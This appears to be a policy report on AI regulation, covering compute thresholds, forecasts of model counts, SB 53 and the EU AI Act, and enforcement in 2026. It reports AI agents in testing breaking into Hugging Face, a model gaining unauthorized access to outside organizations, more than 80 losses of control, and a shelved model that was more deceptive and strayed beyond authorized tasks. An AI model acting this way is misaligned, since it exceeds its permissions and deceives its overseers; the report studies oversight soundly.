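Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, including its weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. To make a prediction, the computer does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

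Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches Epoch AI's figure. The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU's cutoff for systemic risk but little more than a third of California's cutoff. By the same formula, a model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the EU's 10^23 figure, more than Llama 3.1-405B used.

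For models that send each token through only part of their network, the formula should use the number of parameters active for a single token, which may be a small fraction of the total. A regulator who used the total would overestimate the compute, possibly by a factor of ten or more.

Many developers publish neither number. An outsider can then estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, if those are known, or by working backwards from the model's test scores. Epoch AI tried the test-score method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its database labels a figure "confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten, and "speculative" within a factor of thirty. A "likely" estimate of 2 × 10^25 therefore covers a range from 2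 × 10^24, well below the EU's cutoff, to 2 × 10^26, well above California's.

A developer knows much more than outsiders do about how much computation its model used. Heim and Koessler add that the cloud company supplying the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without learning how the model works. Public estimates are good enough to judge roughly how many models a cutoff covers, but a regulator should get the figure for a particular model from the developer and check it with the supplier.

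Even with perfect records, two rules can count the same model's training computation differently. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning used so little computation by comparison and because other companies repeat it many times on the same model. The EU and California also count later training. The choice made little difference when later training was 1% of the total, but developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of initial training and the same amount of reinforcement learning totals 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's cutoff, but it would fall below that cutoff if only the initial training counted, as Heim and Koessler propose.

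### How many models exceed each cutoff

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It couldn't rule out another 22, though they were probably below that level. It had searched recent releases from companies with enough chips to train at that scale, the top of the main performance rankings, and the most downloaded large models. Twelve developers made the 33 models, 19 of which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

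Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so they could fall below the cutoff if those estimates are slightly too high. Three others generate video. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, weren't sure whether the AI Act would treat video generators as general-purpose, but the Commission's guidelines, published three months later, explicitly name text-to-video models.

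Epoch has forecast how fast these numbers will grow, and so have Kumar and Manning. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch's run from a scenario in which investment levels off to one in which it booms.

| Source | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, count | April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, count | Mid-2025 | 33, possibly 22 more | At least 2 |
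| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2026 | – | 10 |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2028 | – | 80 |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

Epoch projected the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar, and the length of the run. If past trends continue, the largest run will grow 4.6-fold a year. Epoch assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, and counted how many would exceed each cutoff. Kumar and Manning projected that the computation available for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models, dropping to 30% from 2027 onward, and divided that share among models of different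 sizes.

In both forecasts, the number of models that exceed a fixed cutoff grows by more each year. At first only the largest training runs exceed it, but as computing gets cheaper, the much larger group of ordinary models does too. Epoch expects a run of 10^26 FLOP, the largest in the world in early 2025, to be average by 2030. A cutoff ten times higher would at first delay this growth by only about a year, and would still cover more than 100 models by 2030.

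The two forecasts broadly agree, although Epoch's count of models above 10^26 FLOP reaches about 80 roughly a year before Kumar and Manning's. Both teams used Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. The database also leaves out many smaller models. Epoch thought at least 324 models were above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough to include. These omissions matter little when a cutoff is near the compute used for the largest models, but they will matter more for the EU's 10^25 FLOP cutoff as the largest training runs grow further beyond it.

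Neither forecast estimates how many models would owe duties under a particular law. Kumar and Manning note that the EU wouldn't regulate a model available only in China, which lowers the number. They also note that companies modifying a model might owe duties of their own, which would raise it, though the one-third rule has kept this increase small for now. Epoch treats all versions built on the same training run as one model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

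Epoch AI's published list is too old to test the forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and its newer figures suggest that public information about training compute is becoming scarce. In September 2026, Epoch still gave xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in December 2026 would be around 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

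Either training runs have stopped growing or companies no longer publish enough for anyone to estimate their size. The second is more likely, given how much companies now spend. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a size no model had reached in 2023, would cost about 1% of that at Clark's 2024 prices, which is a minor expense for the richest developers.

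A regulator therefore can't rely on public lists to find out whom a rule covers, and needs developers to notify it. In late August 2026 the European Commission confirmed its first formal requests for information since gaining the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Huxiu reports that they went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission can question any provider of a general-purpose model, so some of these companies may not have a model above 10^25. The number therefore doesn't quite confirm Clark's prediction, but it does show that the Commission's work extends well beyond a handful of leading labs.

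### Whether training compute still tracks capability

Counting models is useful only if the cutoff picks out the right ones. The debate over whether compute can do this took shape in 2024, when the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too unstable to base regulation on and that any cutoff might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised some real problems but misjudged the purpose of the cutoffs. They argued, as the George Washington article does, that compute should serve only as a first filter. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs.

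Both sides accept that compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is. They disagree about whether it is good enough for choosing which models to examine. A first filter can include many harmless models as long as it misses few dangerous ones, so the most important evidence concerns capable models trained with little compute.

Heim and Koessler's case rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic, with performance jumping at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. More compute generally makes a model more capable, but nobody can predict how much it will take for a particular dangerous ability to appear.

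Epoch AI's attempt to infer models' compute from their test scores gives a rough idea of how closely the two are linked. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small when the models differ in compute by a factor of more than 50. But one estimate put a model on the wrong side of the EU's cutoff, which is the kind of mistake a regulator should worry about. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the cutoff, but Epoch AI would have estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores alone, which is above it. The method underestimated the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B, but both the estimate and the actual figure were above the cutoff.

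The link also weakens over time, because better training methods produce the same ability with less compute. Estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, according to Epoch AI. The George Washington article cites research that found a rate between these, with better methods having the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. The EU adopted its cutoff in June 2024. Two and a half years later, matching a 10^25 FLOP model from that month would take about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the slowest of these rates, 10^24 at the middle one, and 1.5 × 10^23 at the fastest.

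Whether that is a problem depends on what the law is meant to cover. If a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, for example because it lets an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, then the cutoff now misses models it would once have covered. If the law is aimed at the most advanced models of the day, as the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, then the cutoff covers too many models. Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, is on Epoch's list with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, although nobody would now call it advanced. A fixed cutoff can cover outdated models and at the same time leave out new, efficient ones.

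Compute counts also miss most of the ability a model gains from work done after the main training run, whether or not a regulator includes the compute used for that work. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can raise a model's abilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. In 2024 it typically took about 1% of the original compute, so adding it to the total, as the EU does, barely changes the count. The growth of reinforcement learning helps slightly, because a cumulative count now includes more of the work that makes a model capable.

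The cutoffs don't count computation at run time. Since late 2024, developers have sold "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer, and the same model usually does better when it can work for longer. Epoch AI thinks that three of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but all three do better than it on difficult mathematics problems. Epoch also stopped estimating the training compute of reasoning models from their scores, because it couldn't separate the effect of training from that of computation at run time.

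Run-time computation is growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had increased 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw capacity of AI chips had increased 2.6-fold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the main compute rules and found that none imposes a duty based on run-time computation. The AI Act is a partial exception, because it counts the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, which involves running a model. Ansari even claims that training compute no longer determines the capability of the most advanced systems.

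Capability can clearly rise without any increase in the training compute that a rule counts, because run-time computation also improves a model. Training compute can still be a guide to capability, since a model with more training generally gains from the extra run-time computation too, and developers keep paying for both. Ansari would keep training cutoffs as a first screen and add separate rules for deployed systems, which is close to what Heim and Koessler concluded two years earlier.

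The evidence supports using compute to find the handful of models at the top, which nobody has yet matched cheaply, but gives much weaker support to treating a model just below the cutoff as safe. The lag between the two groups can be short. In October 2026, Epoch found that the best model anyone could download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the hacking ability that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. A regulator who examines the leading models closely therefore learns what less expensive ones may soon be able to do, but has only a few months to act on it.

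### Cutoffs based on the company

Laws can also apply to developers according to their size. The most obvious advantage is that companies are fewer and easier to find than models. Epoch's 33 models came from 12 developers, and the number of companies doesn't grow when one of them releases a new version every few weeks. Nobody has forecast how many developers will exceed each compute cutoff, and Epoch AI lists such a forecast as a priority for further work.

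A company-based rule, applied to developers above a certain size, could cover every model they build, including those they never release. This became a practical issue in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huxiu argues that the AI Act may not have applied to those models, however much compute they took. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and its duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they keep in-house may still be covered. If Huxiu is right, lowering the compute cutoff would not bring unreleased models like these under the Act.

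American state laws have moved some way in this direction. Huxiu notes that a new Illinois law can be triggered by developing a model, not only by releasing it. But in California and Illinois the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, and the laws address internal use more indirectly, through risk assessments and yearly outside audits.

Revenue is the simplest measure of a company's size, because accountants already check it. It also spares small companies duties they could hardly afford. But it measures sales, and a lab can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. A lab with $5 billion from investors and no product could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and still escape the heaviest duties under California's test. A profitable software company that only runs other developers' models would also be exempt, which seems right. California imposes those duties only on developers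 with both high compute and high revenue, so its test leaves out more developers than either measure would alone. A legislature more worried about missing a dangerous lab than about burdening a small one could apply the duties to developers that meet either threshold, or replace revenue with spending on computation.

Greg Jensen's proposal to regulate any company with more than 5% of American or global computing power could cover a lab that has no sales. It would also cover run-time computation, since the same chips can train a model or run it. But it would miss a developer that rents modest amounts of computing power and uses them efficiently.

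The number of users measures how far harm could spread. Bommasani and colleagues mention it as an alternative to compute and recommend that lawmakers decide what a rule should achieve before choosing a measure. The number of users is a sensible measure for a duty to report accidents after release, because a widely used model can do damage without being especially advanced. It is not useful for a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. The European Commission (2025) has published research on how to measure a model's reach, along with studies of compute cutoffs and of how to recognize high-impact capabilities.

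### Cutoffs based on tested capability

Testing for dangerous abilities comes closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, and the AI Act already allows it. Under Article 51, compute only creates a presumption. The underlying condition is that a model has high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", but the article sets no score that a model must reach. Developers can easily tell when the presumption applies because it starts above 10^25 FLOP, but a developer just below that cutoff would have to guess whether the Commission might find its model too capable.

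Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better indicator of risk than compute, but think it unsuitable as a first filter because good tests are expensive and come late. They suggest combining compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, and compute with user numbers to identify the most widely used. How a law combines these measures matters as much as which ones it uses. If it requires tests only for models above the compute cutoff, the results can justify exempting a harmless model above the cutoff, but dangerous models below it go undetected. The Commission can in principle fill this gap by designating models below 10^25 FLOP, provided that somebody examines them and the scientific panel learns the results.

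The computation a model uses at run time can also affect whether it meets a capability cutoff. A model may fail a hacking test when it has ten minutes and no tools, but pass when it has ten hours and can run its own code. A capability cutoff therefore has to specify how much computation the testers may use and which tools the model gets. Otherwise a developer and a regulator could test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies.

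## Whether AI obligations change what developers do

Whether AI laws bind the developers they cover depends on what the laws require and what those developers would have done anyway. Their conduct before the laws took effect is the best available guide to the second, although some may have acted early because they expected a law.

The largest developers had already made voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a safety framework in 2023, and Google followed in 2024. These frameworks list the dangers a company tests for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of such commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

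| Duty | What the laws demand | What the largest developers did before | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California: publish one and follow it | Most had published one | A penalty for not following it |
| Report incidents | California: tell the state within 15 days. EU: report serious incidents | Disclosed what they chose to | A duty and a deadline |
| Report risks from internal use | California: send the state a summary, normally every three months | Sent no regular reports | Almost everything |
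| Test models | EU: evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. California: explain whether and how the developer assesses catastrophic risk | Tested major models before release | The EU can check the tests |
| Outside audit | California: disclose how far outsiders took part in risk assessments. Illinois: a yearly audit | Invited outsiders to test some models | The audit in Illinois |
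| Power to stop a release | EU: the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California: none | Decided for themselves | The EU's power |

The duty to report on internal use departs most clearly from earlier practice. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house. The developer may propose a different schedule if it is reasonable. The duty covers only assessments the developer has carried out, so a developer that does fewer of them has less to report.

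### Holding a company to its own promises

California gives developers few instructions about what a framework should contain. The bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures, according to a State Assembly analysis. A developer must explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

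A company that promises ten tests and runs nine therefore breaks the law, even though it runs more tests than a compliant company that promised only five. This gives developers a reason to promise less. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the approach because it leaves room for experiment and avoids rigid technical rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

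The penalty is also small relative to the largest developers' revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million revenue test and about 0.003% for one with $30 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the AI Act. For the $30 billion developer, 3% is $900 million. A bill that two US senators introduced in September 2026 would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At that rate, a single violation would reach California's maximum in four days.

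Suppose that keeping a promise would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $20 million in sales. If the fine for a breach is $1 million and the state has a one-in-five chance of catching it, the expected fine is $200,000. A developer that cared only about money would break the promise. Bad publicity, lawsuits and objections from its own staff may deter it far more than the fine, but most of those pressures existed before the law.

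New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it has no track record yet. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CalMatters (2025) cited a report that New York would substantially rewrite the law to align it with California's, which contains no such ban. Governor Hochul's office, announcing the agreement, described one duty stricter than California's, a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours. Because the same large companies operate in both states, New York's deadline may become the one they follow.

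### OpenAI's two frameworks

One public dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerns whether OpenAI followed a document it wrote to satisfy the law. OpenAI published the document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, some months after the law took effect. The company promised to assess every new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Each model would receive a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier would require certain precautions.

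The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then looked for those tiers in the documents OpenAI published with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It found none, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

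The four dangers are the same ones companies are meant to assess under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, so regulation probably shaped the new document. It is less clear whether it shaped the testing. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, in which case the law could have changed its work in a way outsiders can't see. If it never assigned them, the law produced a new document but changed little about how OpenAI assesses new models. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

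### An incident outside the reporting duty

The July break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of incident reporting. According to California's later complaint, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

SB 53 did not require it to. State officials said the attack fell short of the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute's definitions suggest why. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

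SB 53 thus has another cutoff, a high bar for which incidents developers must report. The best-known AI incident of the year didn't meet it, even though the law was in force. A lower bar would have led to a report, but a lower compute cutoff would have made no difference because the developer was already large enough to be covered.

A reporting deadline also does little good if the developer doesn't know what its models are doing. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. A duty to monitor might therefore matter more than a shorter deadline.

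In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A company that has already decided to report incidents like the hack loses little from a rule that makes its rivals report them too. A wider reporting duty might therefore change nothing OpenAI does as long as its present policy lasts, but still bind other developers.

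The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not yet public. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymized summary in 2027.

### The law behind California's suit

California opened an investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public-nuisance provision that dates from 1872, but not SB 53.

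The remedies come from those older laws too. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants court orders to end the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Because the complaint names two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI has acknowledged, or $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users.

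SB 53 could still support the suit, because California courts let the state treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53. But in the complaint's introduction, he uses that allegation to support a claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The state could have brought the same two claims without SB 53, so the suit is poor evidence that SB 53 binds anyone.

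OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. If Bonta wins an order that dictates how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its experiments, a nineteenth-century nuisance law will have constrained a frontier developer more tightly than the statute written for that purpose.

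### The European Commission's first four months

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models.

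The powers arrived days after the Hugging Face break-in, of which the EU had no early warning. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", according to Yicai. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that soon received a request for information.

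According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent those first formal requests on August 24. Less than three weeks later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

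By mid-October the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI about the break-in and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is the best evidence so far that the Act can require developers to disclose more than they volunteer. If the companies hand over records they had chosen to withhold, the duty to answer binds, whether or not safety improves.

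Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it is unclear how it applies to unreleased models. The Commission had not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall by early December. Four months is too short to expect one, since a regulator normally has to gather evidence and hear the company's defence first. The power to recall models could also make developers take more care without being used, if they believe the threat.

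The EU and California still rely on developers to report how much compute they used. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no jurisdiction with a compute rule had an independent technical way to check the figure. Checking with a cloud company only partly helps, because a developer may own its chips or split its work among several providers.

### Capability thresholds and the "Critical" rating

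Developers also set capability thresholds for themselves in their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. For example, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

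OpenAI has loosened what these levels require. The first version, from December 2023, barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards. The 2025 version replaced that ban with a judgement about whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It still required OpenAI to halt further development if a model reached Critical, until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that another revision was coming.

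OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level, and released the model in September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later published results that support the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, so the result somewhat overstates how easily they would breach a real company.

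The threshold therefore seems to have measured something real, but the rating's effect is harder to identify. The rating didn't keep GPT-6 Astra from the public, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the 2025 instruction still applied, OpenAI must have concluded that its safeguards met the Critical standard. The rating may have led to stronger safeguards than a High rating would have, but nobody has published a comparison that would show this. Such a comparison would require knowing what OpenAI had planned to do before it saw the test results.

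The legal force of the rating is also uncertain. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, and OpenAI treats its Frontier Governance Framework as that document. The Critical rating is part of a different document, the Preparedness Framework. If a court treated the two as separate, OpenAI could break a promise attached to the rating without violating SB 53. If the court treated them as a single policy, the company's strictest commitments would be enforceable under the law for as long as OpenAI left them in place.

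### Pauses that no known law required

OpenAI made larger changes to its plans in the same months for other reasons. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

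OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

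These decisions interrupted training and led the company to give up a release. No one has shown that a reporting law has had as large an effect. No known legal order required any of these decisions. SB 53 does not give California the power to halt training or block a release, the RAISE Act was not yet in effect, and the Commission had not announced any restriction on OpenAI's models.

The law could still have influenced OpenAI. By the time of the September pause, the Commission had sent its first requests and publicly mentioned recalls, and OpenAI could foresee lawsuits. SB 53 might also have mattered if the standards that GPT-6.1 Astra failed were part of OpenAI's published framework, because releasing the model would then have been a violation. But the break-in alone gave OpenAI strong reasons to act, including the risk that its agents would attack someone else or OpenAI itself. The August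 announcement also came before the first European requests. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI acted mainly out of alarm at the incidents, and that legal pressure played a smaller part.

OpenAI can reverse these decisions, however, so a law requiring the same isolation from the internet could bind OpenAI later even if it changed nothing today. The law might also bind other developers immediately.

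Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord falls between a private decision and a law, because its commitments are voluntary but the government has since set deadlines for them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

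Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have safety teams, so the promise to have one requires nothing new of them. It could require more of Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. The commitment to an outside auditor is more demanding, since developers have so far mostly chosen which outsiders may examine which models. Its value will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish an unfavourable finding. The auditors will also start work before the minimum standards exist, so at first they may have little to measure a company against.

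### What a report is worth if conduct stays the same

Defenders of disclosure laws argue that they give governments useful evidence, and don't claim that they transform developers' behaviour at once. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, starts from the premise that AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench the wrong policy, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Bommasani and colleagues add that incident reports can help regulators act under powers they already have.

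A reporting law could pay for itself even if no developer changed anything in response to it. Suppose a legislature is considering a containment rule that would cost developers $1 billion. The rule would prevent $5 billion of damage if dangerous escapes from testing are common, and none if they are rare. Legislators think there is a 10% chance that escapes are common, so the expected benefit is $500 million. That is less than the cost, so without more information they reject the rule. Accurate reports would let them adopt it only if escapes are common, for an average gain of 10% of the $4 billion net benefit, or $400 million.

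That value disappears if the reports can't change the decision, either because legislators would reject the rule regardless or because the reports leave out too much. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. If legislators would adopt the rule after learning of 50 incidents but saw only the public ones, they would wrongly reject it while believing they were well informed.

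Showing that reporting informed later action would require a decision that officials can trace to a report, and good reason to think they would have decided differently without it. For example, the first summary from California's Office of Emergency Services might reveal several escapes that nobody outside the companies knew about, and the legislature might then widen the definition of an incident. If the legislature widens it because of Hugging Face, it will be responding to a public announcement that SB 53 did not require.

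So far, officials have mostly obtained their information in ways other than mandatory reporting. EU officials read about the break-in on a blog. California learned of the 80 incidents during an investigation, and the California Department of Justice complains that even then OpenAI withheld the details and answered subpoenas largely with material it had already published. The information did lead to action, which supports the idea behind reporting laws, but the way officials obtained it suggests that a reporting duty must be backed by an investigator. The Carnegie report likewise concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

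The duties apply to too few companies for a statistical comparison to show whether they change conduct. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above the EU's cutoff included models from only twelve developers, and fewer developers meet California's tests for both compute and revenue. Suppose a law covers six developers, and a researcher compares them with six similar ones that it doesn't cover. Five of the covered developers start hiring outside auditors, and only one of the others does. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time, so even this result would miss the usual 5% standard. In practice, the six similar companies don't exist, because developers below the cutoffs are smaller and less advanced.

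Counting models instead of companies would give a larger sample but not much more evidence, because a company's releases all come from the same policies. Comparing states would not help much either when the same firms operate in all of them. The Hugging Face break-in happened in the first year of SB 53 and days before the EU's enforcement powers began, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the laws with those of the incident.

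Evidence from inside the companies is more promising. An investigator could compare a developer's testing plans from before and after a law, read the emails in which staff explained the change, and check whether the company applied it in countries where no law required it. If OpenAI's records showed that it first budgeted for loss-of-control tests because a regulator would ask for the results, that would be better evidence of a binding duty than any correlation across six firms.

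## The costs of a rule that is too strict or too wide

A duty costs money even if it doesn't change a firm's conduct, because the firm has to prepare reports and a regulator has to read them. It usually costs more if it does change conduct. A regulator can go too far by demanding too much of the firms a rule covers, or by covering firms that do too little harm to justify the expense.

### The break-even condition

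Covering a firm is worthwhile when:

expected harm × share of harm prevented > compliance cost + regulator's cost

Expected harm is the damage the firm would do to others without the rule, multiplied by the probability of that damage. Compliance cost includes staff, testing, and what customers lose if the firm delays a product or makes fewer loans.

The table applies the condition to two invented developers. The basic requirement prevents 10% of the harm and costs $6 million a year per developer, including the regulator's time. The strict requirement prevents 12% and costs $21 million.

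| | Expected harm per year | Net benefit of the basic requirement | Net benefit of the strict requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $500 million | $50m − $6m = $44m | $60m − $21m = $39m |
| Small developer | $20 million | $2m − $6m = −$4m | $2.4m − $21m = −$18.6m |

Covering the small developer wastes $4 million even under the basic requirement, so a cutoff that includes it is too low. The strict requirement is too strong even for the large developer. It is better than no rule, but $5 million worse than the basic requirement. Raising the cutoff would exempt the small developer but leave the requirement too strict for the large one.

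Dividing a requirement's cost by the share of harm it prevents gives the smallest expected harm that justifies covering a firm. That is $60 million under the basic requirement and $175 million under the strict one. If tightening a requirement raises its cost faster than the share of harm it prevents, the regulator may have to raise the cutoff too.

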